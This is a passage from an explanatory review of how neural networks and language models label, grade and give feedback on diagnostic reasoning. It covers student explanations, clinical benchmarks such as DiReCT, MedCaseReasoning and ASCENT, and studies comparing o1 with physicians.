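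Overlaps are common because people draw conclusions from evidence and often state both in one sentence. Of the 367 overlaps in the medical texts, 342 were between a conclusion and an evaluation of evidence.

Evaluating evidence made up 62% of the steps in the medical texts, and generating evidence made up only 6%. The annotators found 493 conclusions in 650 texts, so at least 157 explanations had no conclusion, perhaps because the students felt they had already answered the first question.

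### Training a network to mark the steps

To turn the task into one a network can learn, Schulz and colleagues gave every word a label for each activity: B if the word begins a passage of that type, I if it continues one and O if it is outside. The last sentence of the student's explanation would look like this:

| Words | Hypothesis | Generating evidence | Evaluating evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
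| In | O | O | O | B |
| the end I decided on an embolism | O | O | O | I |
| because | O | O | B | I |
| the scan showed a clot | O | O | I | I |

The network was a BiLSTM-CRF, a standard design at the time. Its first part, a bidirectional long short-term memory network, carries information through the text from left to right and from right to left, so its result for each word depends on the words on both sides. The network uses this result to calculate a score *E* for every possible label.

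The second part, a conditional random field, chooses the labels for a whole sentence together. It also has a score *T* for how well one label follows another, and it selects the sequence *y* with the highest total:

Σ [*E*(*t*, *y*ₜ) + *T*(*y*ₜ₋₁, *y*ₜ)]

Here *t* is the position of a word in the sentence. Suppose that for evaluating evidence, "because" scores 1.2 for I and 1.0 for B. Taken alone, the word would get an I. But the word before it is an O, and an I can only continue a passage that has already begun. Training gives the step from O to I a very low *T*, so "because" gets a B.

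This design assigns one label to each word, whereas "because" needs two. Schulz and colleagues tried three solutions:

- **Separate networks.** Four networks each look for one activity, so none of them can use what the others have learned.
- **Joined labels.** One network assigns a single label that combines all four columns of the table, such as O-O-B-I for "because". There are 3⁴ = 81 possible combinations, but only 12 occur in the medical texts.
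- **Shared network.** One network processes the words, and four output layers each label one activity.

They compared these with a simpler network that could mark only one activity per word and gave priority to conclusions, so it would learn to label the student's whole last sentence as a conclusion and miss the evidence in it.

### Why the best score was only 23

All the trained networks had a Hamming loss (the share of wrong yes-or-no decisions) of 0.06 or 0.07 on the medical texts, and the best human annotator had 0.04. Hamming loss makes performance look better than it is here, just as it did for the memory network. Even a program that marked every word as evaluating evidence had a loss of only 0.11.

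Schulz and colleagues therefore added a separate metric for each difficulty, based on the F1 score. Precision is the share of the network's labels that are correct, recall is the share of the correct labels that it finds, and F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Their metrics average F1 over all the categories, giving rare and common ones equal weight. These are the results in medicine for the joined-label network, on a scale of 0 to 100:

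| | Network | Best human annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the boundaries of evaluations | 80.0 | 90.3 |
| Finding the boundaries of conclusions | 65.2 | 85.6 |
| Telling the activities apart | 23.0 | 35.1 |
| Marking evaluations where activities overlap | 66.4 | 76.2 |
| Marking hypotheses where activities overlap | 44.5 | 91.4 |

The scores for telling activities apart are low partly because the highest possible score is 62.5%. A word can belong to any combination of the four activities, including none, which makes 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Only ten of these occur in the medical texts: no activity, each activity alone, and five of the six possible pairs. The other six combinations score zero even for a perfect program, so the maximum is 10 ÷ 16, or 62.5%. If the scores were rescaled to a maximum of 100, the network would score 37 and the best annotator 56.

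Rare pairs lower the scores further. Hypotheses and conclusions overlap only four times in the medical texts, yet that pair counts as much towards the score as all the evaluations of evidence. A program that labelled the six most common combinations perfectly and missed the four rare pairs would score 37.5. The annotator's score of 35.1 therefore does not mean that people mislabelled two-thirds of the words.

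Even so, the network reached only about two-thirds of the human score. Its most frequent mistake was to label other steps as evaluating evidence, the most common step. Like the annotators, it confused hypotheses with conclusions, and when a conclusion contained evidence, it usually marked only the conclusion or only the evidence. The training and test texts also covered the same cases, so the results do not show how well the network would work on explanations of a new case.

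### What the explanations leave out

The students explained their diagnoses after making them. A student who guessed "embolism" on reading about the flight could then look for supporting findings and present them as the route to the answer. The network might label every step correctly even though the student had not reasoned that way. The texts are finished products, so the labels describe how students justify a diagnosis more reliably than how they reach it. Schulz and colleagues nevertheless say that they analyse the process of reasoning, unlike research that treats an argument as a finished product.

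One alternative is to have people think aloud while they work. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025) tested this with problems outside medicine and used language models to code the transcripts. Thinking aloud may have slowed people down, but there was no evidence that it changed which problems they found hard. Problem difficulty correlated at 0.79 between people who thought aloud and people who worked silently, compared with 0.83 within the think-aloud group. This suggests that speaking did not disrupt their reasoning much, though they may still have left some thoughts unspoken. Cost is no longer a great obstacle, since the language model Claude coded all the transcripts in less than two hours for $74.

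A correctly labelled step can still be unsound. If a student writes "The X-ray is normal, so she cannot have an embolism", a network should label an evaluation of evidence and a conclusion, but the inference is wrong because the X-ray can look normal in a patient with an embolism.

### Using the labels to give students feedback

*FAMULUS* (Pfeiffer, Meyer and colleagues, 2019) describes a feedback system built around this kind of network. The system marks the four activities and specific content, such as liver values or the name of a disease. It then looks up each item in a database of comments that experts have written for that case.

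In one case, a 36-year-old woman who was in Zanzibar a month ago has had nausea, diarrhoea and what seems to be a cold for a week. A student writes that a negative blood film excluded malaria and a positive hepatitis test confirmed the diagnosis. The student receives credit from the system for considering a tropical disease and getting the diagnosis right, along with a comment that the diarrhoea should also have suggested a bowel disease. In a test with trainee teachers' explanations, the system took about three seconds per text on an ordinary laptop.

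Because experts write the comments for each case, the system can catch a missing hypothesis, which the activity labels alone could not do. But it selects comments based on which items the network finds in the text, so a student who mentions the right finding but misinterprets it could still get credit.

Sailer, Bauer and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive feedback from artificial neural networks facilitates pre-service teachers' diagnostic reasoning*, tested the method on 178 trainee teachers. The participants diagnosed six simulated pupils with reading, writing or attention problems, working either alone or in pairs. After each case, they received either automatic feedback on their own explanation or a model answer by an expert. Everyone then diagnosed two more pupils alone and without feedback. To measure the quality of a justification, the researchers counted how many of six key pieces of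 evidence it mentioned. These are the results for the last two cases, adjusted for prior knowledge and time spent:

| | Expert's model answer | Automatic feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Key evidence mentioned, trained alone | 33% | 43% |
| Key evidence mentioned, trained in pairs | 35% | 45% |
| Correct diagnosis, trained alone | 74% | 80% |
| Correct diagnosis, trained in pairs | 32% | 71% |

Automatic feedback improved the justifications by about 0.6 pieces of evidence per case, both for people who had trained alone and for pairs. The difference in correct diagnoses was not statistically significant for people who had trained alone. It was large for pairs because they did so badly with the model answer. Sailer and colleagues suggest that working together while comparing their text with an expert's overloaded them. The instructions also did not stress that participants should name a diagnosis,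 so some may have left it out.

The justifications did improve, but the researchers measured nearly the same thing that the feedback taught. The system told participants which symptoms they had failed to mention, and the researchers then counted the symptoms they mentioned. Participants may have learned to write fuller explanations without changing how they reached a diagnosis, which would also explain why those who trained alone were not clearly more accurate.

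In *Facilitating justification, disconfirmation, and transparency in diagnostic argumentation*, Bauer, Sailer and colleagues (2024) looked for a deeper change by reanalysing data from the 60 people who had worked alone. After automatic feedback, they more often combined evidence for their diagnosis with alternative diagnoses and with the sources of their evidence. The difference was modest (*p* = 0.03), and the statistics imply that the test treated the 120 texts as if 120 different people had written them, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

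The main finding was the same outside the laboratory. Bauer, Sailer, Niklas and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based adaptive feedback in simulations for teacher education*, ran the experiment in ordinary online courses with 332 trainee teachers at five German universities. Automatic feedback again led to better justifications than a model answer, but not to more accurate judgements. Trainees who received a model answer wrote no better justifications than those who skipped the simulation. All these participants were trainee teachers choosing among a few learning and behavioural problems, so medical students, who must consider far more possible diagnoses, might respond differently.

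### Language models that grade reasoning

Newer systems grade a text against a rubric, a list of criteria with a score for each, instead of marking every step. *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation* (Schaye, DiTullio and colleagues, 2025) applied this to real admission notes by doctors in training at New York University and the University of Cincinnati. Doctors write these notes early in a hospital stay, so the notes are less affected by hindsight than the students' explanations.

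Human raters graded each note's differential diagnosis and its explanation of the reasoning separately, giving each a 0, 1 or 2. In New York, a small language model trained on the hospital's own notes recognised the lowest and highest grades for the differential well, with AUCs of 0.87 and 0.89 on new notes. For the middle grade, its AUC in earlier tests was 0.57, barely better than guessing, so the researchers gave a note the middle grade if it fitted neither of the others. For explanations, they dropped the three grades and used the model to predict only whether a note deserved the top one. The AUC was 0.85 in New York and, with a different model, 0.75 in Cincinnati.

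In Cincinnati, a simpler program worked better than the language model for the differential diagnosis. It finds disease names and phrases that rank them, then scores the note by a rule. A note with fewer than two diagnoses gets 0, a note with two diagnoses and an explicit ranking gets 2, and anything else gets 1. The rule does not check whether the ranking suits the patient, so a note about the woman from the flight could get full marks even if it ranked a strained muscle above an embolism. Schaye and colleagues intend their programs for feedback, not for high-stakes grading.

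General language models can apply a rubric without training on hundreds of graded notes. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026) had four models grade 122 summaries that medical students had written about simulated patients. Mistral Large did best, matching the experts' exact score 77% of the time when its prompt included three graded examples with reasons. With the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 matched the experts only 71% of the time, even though it gave almost identical scores each time it graded the same summary.

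The models usually agreed with the experts more on yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the facts were correct, than on criteria closer to reasoning, such as whether the student had turned details into medical concepts. On that last criterion, GPT-4o's agreement with the experts was 0.24 without examples and 0.65 with examples and reasons, where 1 is perfect agreement. All four models are older than today's leading ones, and only two experts did the scoring, settling their differences by discussion.

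A language model can also write comments, which are more useful to a student than a score alone. In *Quality of Narrative Feedback Generated by a Large Language Model*, a small pilot study from 2026, experts rated a model's comments on medical students' neurology cases without knowing the source of the comments. For the students' assessments and plans, they rated the comments about as highly as those written by specialists and found no medical errors. The model had a list of the key points for each case, much as the earlier feedback system relied on comments that experts had written in advance.

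## How are language models trained and scored on diagnostic reasoning?

Researchers score language models' reasoning much as the feedback systems assessed students' explanations. Someone writes the reasoning a good answer should contain, and a physician or a second program checks how much of it the model produced. Researchers can also train models on this written reasoning. The models in these studies, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, are older than today's leading ones, so their scores are better evidence about the methods than about what AI can do now.

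DR.BENCH (Gao, Dligach and colleagues, 2023) was an early benchmark, or fixed set of problems for comparing models. Its six tasks draw on ten public datasets. Two test whether a model understands a note, by having it label the note's sections or answer questions about the content. Three require medical knowledge to decide whether one statement follows from another, how each item in a treatment plan relates to the doctor's assessment, or which answer to an exam question is right. In the last, the model writes a list of the patient's problems from a progress note. A model could do well on all six without showing which findings led it to a diagnosis.

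### From a finding to a diagnosis

In *DiReCT*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024) explicitly linked observations in clinical notes to the diagnoses they supported. They used 511 notes from MIMIC-IV, covering 25 disease categories such as asthma and stroke. From each note they kept the complaint, history of the present illness, past illnesses, family history, physical examination and test results, but removed any statement that gave away the final diagnosis. Nine physicians marked the observations that supported the diagnosis, an average of 8.5 per note, and wrote a rationale for each. Three senior experts checked the annotations.

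The physicians followed a diagnostic knowledge graph, which specialists had built from clinical guidelines, to keep the annotations consistent. Each link in the graph either leads from a general diagnosis to a more specific one or connects a medical fact to the diagnosis it supports. The graph for heart failure runs from "suspected heart failure" through "strongly suspected heart failure" and "heart failure" to one of three subtypes, which depend on the ejection fraction. This is the share of its blood that the heart's lower left chamber pumps out with each beat.

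An invented note about a 71-year-old man shows how a physician would work through this graph:

| Observation in the note | Rationale | Diagnosis it supports |
|---|---|---|
| "history of hypertension" | High blood pressure is a risk factor | Suspected heart failure |
| "sleeps on three pillows" | Breathlessness when lying flat is a symptom | Suspected heart failure |
| "both ankles swollen" | Swollen ankles are a symptom | Suspected heart failure |
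| "NT-proBNP 2,400 pg/mL" | This blood marker of strain on the heart is above 125 | Strongly suspected heart failure |
| "left atrial volume index 42 mL/m²" | The ultrasound value is above 34 | Heart failure |
| "ejection fraction 32%" | The value is below 40% | Heart failure with reduced ejection fraction |

A model cannot complete the second row by matching words, because the graph mentions breathlessness when lying flat but not pillows.

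Wang and colleagues set two tasks. In both, a model *M* receives the note *R* and must return the final diagnosis *d* and an explanation *E*, which is a set of rows like those in the table. In the first task it also receives *G*, the sequence of diagnoses without the medical facts. In the second it receives the full graph *K*:

*d*, *E* = *M*(*R*, *G*)

*d*, *E* = *M*(*R*, *K*)

In the researchers' own system, the language model first chooses a disease category, then collects observations from each part of the note, and then moves through the graph one diagnosis at a time. A model told to extract everything from the whole note at once found at most four observations.

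Suppose a model names the right subtype for the man and lists five observations: the pillows, the NT-proBNP, the left atrium, the ejection fraction and the fact that he used to smoke. Four of these are among the physician's six, and the two lists together contain seven different observations, so the completeness of the model's observations is 4 ÷ 7 = 0.57. If the model also attaches the NT-proBNP to "heart failure" instead of "strongly suspected heart failure", only three rows match in full. Its explanation score is then 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 for the four shared observations, or 3 ÷ 7 = 0.43 for all seven. Wang and colleagues call this score faithfulness, but it measures agreement with physicians, not whether the stated reasons produced the answer.

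A wrong link can also lead to a wrong diagnosis. One real patient in the collection had briefly lost sight in one eye and had a haematoma (a collection of blood) deep in the brain. The physicians used the loss of sight to support "suspected stroke" and the haematoma to support "haemorrhagic stroke", which is caused by bleeding. GPT-4 treated the loss of sight as proof of an ischaemic stroke, which is caused by a blocked artery, and the haematoma as a minor clue.

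GPT-4 turbo gave the best explanations of the seven models tested. Its results depended heavily on what it received with the note:

| Received with the note | Correct diagnosis | Completeness of observations | Explanation score, shared observations | Explanation score, all observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| List of possible diagnoses | 64% | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
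| Sequence of diagnoses (*G*) | 61% | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Full graph (*K*) | 61% | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.27 |

With only a list of diagnoses, GPT-4 was right about as often as with the full graph, but its explanations matched the physicians' far less. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because a model that has not been given the graph has no basis for attaching NT-proBNP to a stage called "strongly suspected heart failure". Wang and colleagues likewise attribute the 7% in the first row to wording, because the models' disease names often did not match the reference. They also used different prompts for the first two rows, so those rows are only roughly comparable.

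### Reasons from published cases

Because annotating notes by hand is slow, *MedCaseReasoning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses reasoning that clinicians have already published in case reports. In a case report, doctors describe a patient, usually one with a rare or puzzling illness, and often explain which diseases they considered and why they ruled them out.

The researchers started with 98,994 open-access reports and kept the 28,313 that contained the word "differential". A language model, o4-mini, turned each report into a description of the patient, a list of the clinicians' reasons and a final diagnosis, and rated its quality. A second model checked the result against the original report. This left 14,489 cases, of which 897 form the test set. Four physicians reviewed 100 cases and judged the reasons faithful to the report and clinically relevant in 93% of them.

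The main measure is reasoning recall, the share of the reasons in a case report that also appear in the model's chain of thought, averaged over all cases. In one report, a patient with Wilson disease, which makes copper build up in the body, developed psychosis after a liver transplant. The doctors diagnosed schizophrenia after ruling out a return of Wilson disease, a side effect of the anti-rejection drug, and other illnesses or substance use. Llama 3.1 8B, a small general model, gave one of these three reasons and answered "post-liver-transplant psychosis". After training on other case reports, it gave all three reasons and the right diagnosis.

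The trained model got a full score even though one of its reasons was unsound. It cited a low blood level of one anti-rejection drug as evidence against the patient having rejected the liver after missing doses, but missed doses would cause a low level. Recall does not penalise an unsound reason if the reference reasons are also present.

To prepare the training text, each model joined the listed reasons for a case into a continuous passage. The researchers used the same model for joining and for training, so that a stronger model could not add knowledge of its own. These are the results on the test set, where "after training" means after training on the case reports:

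| Model | Reasoning recall | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Not measured | 47.0% | 64.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.2% | 32.0% | 48.0% |
| MedReason-8B | 40.7% | 24.8% | 38.2% |
| MedReason-8B after training | 52.2% | 30.3% | 50.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.1% | 16.1% | 33.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after training | 48.5% | 27.8% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.4% | 17.4% | 28.7% |
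| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 48.6% | 24.9% | 42.5% |

OpenAI does not release o3's full chain of thought, so the researchers could not measure its recall. Training raised accuracy over ten attempts by an average of 41% and recall by 29%, both relative to their starting values. The paper's abstract mistakenly swaps these two figures. All three trained models also improved on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which were not in the training data.

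Wu and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the diagnoses alone, so the models may have become more accurate from training on 13,000 correct answers, whether or not the reasons helped.

### Training on reasons and training on answers

Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Arguments*, made that comparison on the same cases. Their main purpose was to train models to argue by the scheme of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who divided an argument into six parts. For the woman from the flight, if her chest X-ray were clear, the argument might go like this:

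| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | She has a pulmonary embolism |
| Data, or evidence | Sudden breathlessness, pain on breathing in, a fast heartbeat, oestrogen |
| Warrant | A clot in a lung artery can cause the first three, and oestrogen makes clots more likely |
| Backing | Medical guidelines recognise these signs and this risk factor |
| Rebuttal | Pneumonia would explain her cough and fever, but the X-ray shows no inflamed lung |
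| Qualifier | The diagnosis is uncertain until she has a scan |

The training has three stages. A model first learns to extract the evidence and list possible diagnoses, then to justify the leading diagnosis and argue against the others, and finally to state a conclusion and how certain it is. DeepSeek-R1 generated several versions of each part, an automated judge rated them from 1 to 5, and the highest-rated versions became the training text.

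The judge also scored the trained models. Zhan and colleagues turned its ratings of the claim into a diagnosis score from 0 to 100, and its ratings of the other five parts into a reasoning score on the same scale. A partly correct diagnosis gets 50, so the diagnosis score is not the share of cases a model got right. They tested four small models, with 3 to 8 billion weights each. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were typical:

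| Training | Diagnosis score | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| None, but with a prompt for a full argument | 26.3 | 65.5 |
| Diagnoses only | 31.7 | 63.7 |
| Diagnoses and the clinicians' reasons from the case reports | 32.1 | 60.8 |
| Toulmin arguments, all at once | 30.1 | 70.8 |
| Toulmin arguments, in three stages | 32.6 | 72.8 |
| Toulmin arguments all at once, then rewards for correct diagnoses | 32.8 | 73.1 |

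Adding the clinicians' reasons improved the diagnosis score by only 0.1 to 0.4 points across the four models, so most of the accuracy gain that Wu and colleagues reported probably came from training on the diagnoses. The three-stage method scored about one point higher on diagnosis than training on diagnoses alone. It scored about nine points higher on reasoning, but a reasoning score is hard to interpret for a model trained to output only a diagnosis.

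The model in the last row of the table was also trained with reinforcement learning. It wrote eight arguments for each case, and training made those that ended in the correct diagnosis more likely. The reasoning score rose from 70.8 to 73.1, even though training did not reward the quality of the arguments. But the model had already learned to write Toulmin arguments before this phase, so the result does not show that rewarding correct answers is enough to teach reasoning. For a model with 3 billion weights, training with the three-stage method took less than half as much computing time, not counting the time spent generating the arguments.

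Staged training most clearly improved the qualifier, the model's expressed confidence in its answer. Zhan and colleagues ran the smaller Qwen model five times on each of 50 cases. After training on all the arguments at once, the model was right 35% of the time when it expressed high confidence and 29% when it expressed low confidence, so its confidence barely predicted its accuracy. After three-stage training, the figures were 82% and 14%. Wrong answers given with high confidence fell from 17.4% to 3.1% of all answers.

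### Scoring each stage of a case

Both of these projects give the model a complete case. *ASCENT* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead scores the inference the model should make at each stage. It divides 1,238 medical exam questions into 3,078 problems, with separate steps for the history, examination, laboratory tests, imaging and other results. The reference answer for each step gives an "impression" (the disorder or body system to suspect at that point) and a reason for it.

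In one example, a 29-year-old woman has extreme fatigue and painful joints, and the expected impression is "autoimmune diseases". After her blood tests, the expected impression becomes "antiphospholipid syndrome", in which antibodies make the blood clot too easily. At each step, the model sees the findings so far and the reference impressions from earlier steps, so a mistake at one step does not affect the next.

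Another model, GPT-4.1, labels each impression as correct, too specific, too broad or unrelated. Only correct ones count towards the F1 score. The reasons do not enter this score, so ASCENT mainly measures whether a model reaches the right intermediate conclusions. On the 305 test problems, the nine models and their trained versions included these:

| Model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 onwards | Overall |
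|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-32B trained on reasoning about complete cases | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-32B trained on ASCENT | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| o3-mini | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

Training on reasoning about complete cases did not improve the overall score, but training on individual steps raised it by 0.11. Almost all of that gain was in precision. The model gave fewer wrong impressions, perhaps partly because it learned how specific the annotators liked an impression to be. The trained version of Qwen2.5-32B reached 0.63 when it had to state a reason before each impression.

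Choi and colleagues also ran a test in which each model received its own earlier impressions instead of the reference ones. o3-mini's score fell from 0.72 to 0.10, and the model never recovered after a first wrong impression. The researchers conclude that errors carry over from step to step. However, o3-mini's score also fell from 0.66 to 0.14 at the first step, where there was no earlier impression to carry over. Something else about the two tests must also have differed, so the fall does not reliably measure how errors spread.

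### Whose reasoning is the reference?

The physicians who annotated DiReCT's notes knew each patient's final diagnosis, and doctors write case reports after solving the case. These references, like the medical students' explanations, are better examples of how to justify a diagnosis than of how to find one.

The model DeepSeek-R1 drafted the reference answers for 558 of ASCENT's questions. Two reviewers with medical training checked every draft but left 57% unchanged. DeepSeek-R1 then came second in the test, perhaps partly because it had drafted some of the reference answers.

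A model can also lose marks for good reasoning that differs from the reference. In DiReCT, every additional observation lowers the completeness score, even if a doctor would consider it relevant. In ASCENT, a model that suspects lupus in the woman with painful joints would probably lose marks for being too specific, since the reference says only "autoimmune diseases". Longer lists lose marks too. GPT-5.2 found 65% of the reference impressions and o3-mini 71%, but only 44% of GPT-5.2's impressions counted as correct, compared with 72% of o3-mini's. A doctor who lists three to five possible diseases early on, as teachers recommend, could do badly by this measure. Choi and colleagues have not yet tested any doctors on it.

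Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring only recall, because a case report rarely contains every valid reason. But a model can then score higher by writing more. Across models, recall rose with the length of the chain of thought (a correlation of 0.79).

Scoring the order of steps raises the same difficulty. *MedConsultBench* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derived rules for questioning patients from 35,792 real online consultations. A model loses marks for reversing two types of question if doctors asked them in the same order in at least 80% of the consultations that contained both. A doctor with a good reason to reverse them would also lose marks.

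### Can a program mark the reasoning?

Physicians are too slow and expensive to mark thousands of rationales, so all of these projects use language models as judges. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, tested how well this works. Experts wrote step-by-step rationales for 500 difficult medical questions, about diagnosis and nine other subjects, and scored the rationales of twelve models. The researchers then compared the experts' scores with automatic ones:

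| Method | Correlation with experts' scores |
|---|---|
| Measures of text similarity | −0.17 to 0.45 |
| Language model without a reference rationale | 0.01 to 0.27 |
| Language model with the experts' rationale as a reference | 0.68 to 0.87 |

Without a reference, the judge scored the models far too high, giving all twelve between 0.82 and 0.91, while the experts' scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.76. With a reference, it ranked the models almost as the experts did, and the scoring took 52 minutes and cost $0.80, compared with about 62 hours of expert time.

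Scores also depend on which model is the judge. Larger judges gave one model's rationales about 0.52 to 0.55, but smaller ones gave the same rationales 0.70 to 0.89. One of the smaller judges was an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, the size that Wang and colleagues used to score DiReCT. Their judge's task was easier, because it only had to decide whether two observations or two rationales meant the same thing. It agreed with three physicians on about 89% of observations and 84% of rationales in 100 notes. These averages lie outside the confidence intervals printed beside them, so at least one set of figures must be wrong. Replacing the judge with GPT-4 changed the scores by no more than five points.

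The other checks are less thorough. One physician reviewed 89 of the decisions behind Wu and colleagues' recall figures and agreed with 84. Choi and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-4.1, only with another model, GPT-5.2. The two models' verdicts rarely contradicted each other directly, but GPT-5.2 accepted 21 of the 51 impressions that GPT-4.1 had labelled too specific.

Zhan and colleagues' judge receives the correct diagnosis and a scoring guide, but no reference argument. This allows it to credit any sound argument for the diagnosis, but the setup resembles one that worked badly for Zhou and colleagues. Three clinicians therefore used the same guide to score arguments about 50 cases, without knowing which method had produced them. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the judge's, which is fairly good, and they also ranked three-stage training highest.

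However, the clinicians disagreed with the judge about some methods. The judge rated three-stage training and reinforcement learning almost equally, but the clinicians scored them 71 and 61. The judge also ranked models trained on the reasons clinicians gave in case reports below untrained models prompted for a full argument, and the human raters reversed that order. The judge may therefore reward arguments for having the expected parts. This possible bias is more serious because the same judge had selected the training text, so the models learned from arguments it already rated highly.

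### Do good reasons and right answers go together?

Among the models Wu and colleagues tested, those with higher recall tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.71. The published significance level (*p* = 0.0485) implies only eight models, some of which must be trained versions of others. The scoring method may also have raised the correlation. Each model had ten attempts at each case, and the researchers measured recall on a correct attempt if there was one, so the more accurate models were scored on correct attempts more often.

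Other results show that accurate diagnosis and good reasoning do not always go together. In DiReCT, GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 both got 61% of diagnoses right when given the sequence of diagnoses, but their explanation scores for all observations were 0.21 and 0.12 respectively. Zhan and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-7B on whole Toulmin arguments at once gave it a much higher reasoning score than training it on diagnoses, but a slightly lower diagnosis score. Zhou and colleagues' experts gave their highest marks for reasoning to MedGemma-27B, a medical model much smaller than DeepSeek-R1. Qiao and colleagues scored 19 models on whole consultations and found that many correct diagnoses followed incomplete or inefficient questioning.

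Better reasoning can reduce accuracy when a note lacks the evidence for its recorded diagnosis. This was true of 73 of DiReCT's notes. For example, the sputum culture might be blank for a patient with bacterial pneumonia. Physicians had to add a result to each of these notes before they could annotate it, but Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on the notes without the added results. When GPT-4 was given only the sequence of diagnoses, it named the recorded disease in 24 of the 73 notes and stopped before a final diagnosis in seven. When it was given the full graph, which states the evidence that each diagnosis requires, it named the recorded disease in 19 and stopped in 13. In some of the notes where it diagnosed bacterial pneumonia, it cited a cough as its evidence.

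## How well do current language models work through a case from its first symptoms?

In April 2026, two research groups in Boston published results that seem to contradict each other. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, found that OpenAI's o1 models did better than doctors on most tasks. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models, including o1, and concluded that the models are still poor at drawing up a differential diagnosis. Much of the disagreement arises because the two groups used very different rules to score a differential.

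### o1 and the published cases

Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview, an early version of o1, 143 case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which was also the source of INTERNIST-1's test cases. The model received each case presentation all at once and listed possible diagnoses. Two physicians gave each list a Bond score, from 0 (nothing close to the true diagnosis) to 5 (the list includes the exact diagnosis).

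o1-preview included the correct diagnosis in its list in 78.3% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. On 70 cases that other researchers had already given to GPT-4, o1-preview listed the exact or a very close diagnosis 88.6% of the time, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4. The model might have seen some of the older cases in training. It scored 79.8% on cases published before its training data ended and 73.5% on later ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. But those percentages imply only 34 later cases, too few to rule out a modest effect.

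A model can get the top Bond score of 5 without ranking the correct disease first. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, includes the case of a patient with a skin infection caused by the bacterium *Erysipelothrix*. o1-preview ranked anthrax as the most likely diagnosis, tularaemia second and the correct infection third, and scored 5.

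The researchers also asked which tests the model would order next. Physicians judged its plan correct in 87.5% of 136 cases and unhelpful in 1.5%. The scoring did not penalize the model for ordering too many tests. One of the unhelpful plans listed twenty investigations but omitted the blood ammonia test that the patient's doctors had needed.

### Written reasoning and dangerous diseases

Brodeur and colleagues assessed o1-preview's reasoning on 20 teaching cases, each presented in four stages, from the triage presentation to the test results. At each stage the model wrote a summary, a ranked differential and a justification. Two physicians graded these 80 answers with R-IDEA, a ten-point scale that a team led by Schaye developed for grading the reasoning in doctors' notes. Answers earn points for a summary that interprets the case, a prioritised differential, reasons for the leading diagnosis,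 and reasons for or against the alternatives.

| | Perfect R-IDEA scores |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 78 of 80 |
| GPT-4 | 47 of 80 |
| Attending (senior) physicians | 28 of 80 |
| Residents (doctors in training) | 16 of 72 |

This is a large difference, but R-IDEA measures how fully someone documents their reasoning, so a doctor who reasons well but writes only two lines gets a low score. o1-preview was also prompted to include the things that earn points on the scale. The scores for GPT-4 and the doctors came from an earlier study, so the graders in this one knew they were reading a model's work.

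On the same cases, o1-preview was less impressive at listing "cannot-miss" diagnoses, which are diseases so dangerous that a doctor should consider them even if they are unlikely. Embolism is one for the woman from the flight. From the triage information alone, o1-preview listed a median of 92% of the cannot-miss diagnoses in each case, which was not significantly better than GPT-4, the attending physicians or the residents. In a quarter of the cases it listed 62% or fewer. With only 18 usable cases, the comparison could have missed a real advantage, but the model's nearly perfect write-ups clearly did not guarantee that it would list every dangerous diagnosis.

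Results on the remaining written cases were mixed. On five cases about treatment and next steps, the model's median score was 89%, compared with 34% for doctors using their ordinary resources. On six unpublished diagnostic cases, the model scored 97% and the doctors 74%, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

Brodeur and colleagues also had the model estimate pretest and posttest probabilities, and compared its answers with those of 553 clinicians and with reference ranges from the medical literature. These are some of the median estimates from the 2024 version:

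| | Reference range | o1-preview | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before the test | 25–42% | 70% | 80% |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, after a positive test | 2–11% | 10.9% | 70% |
| Urinary infection, after a positive test | 0–8.3% | 90% | 80% |

The model's estimates were closer than the clinicians' on most questions, but they could still be wrong by a factor of ten. For the urinary infection, neither the model's estimate nor the clinicians' would have been a good basis for deciding whether to treat.

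### Seventy-six emergency patients

The most realistic experiment used the records of 76 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The researchers took the text available at three moments: triage, the emergency doctor's assessment, and admission to a ward or intensive care. o1, GPT-4o and two attending physicians each listed up to five diagnoses. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who or what had written them, and when asked to guess, they nearly always answered that they couldn't tell. The table shows how often a list contained the exact or a very close diagnosis:

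| | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

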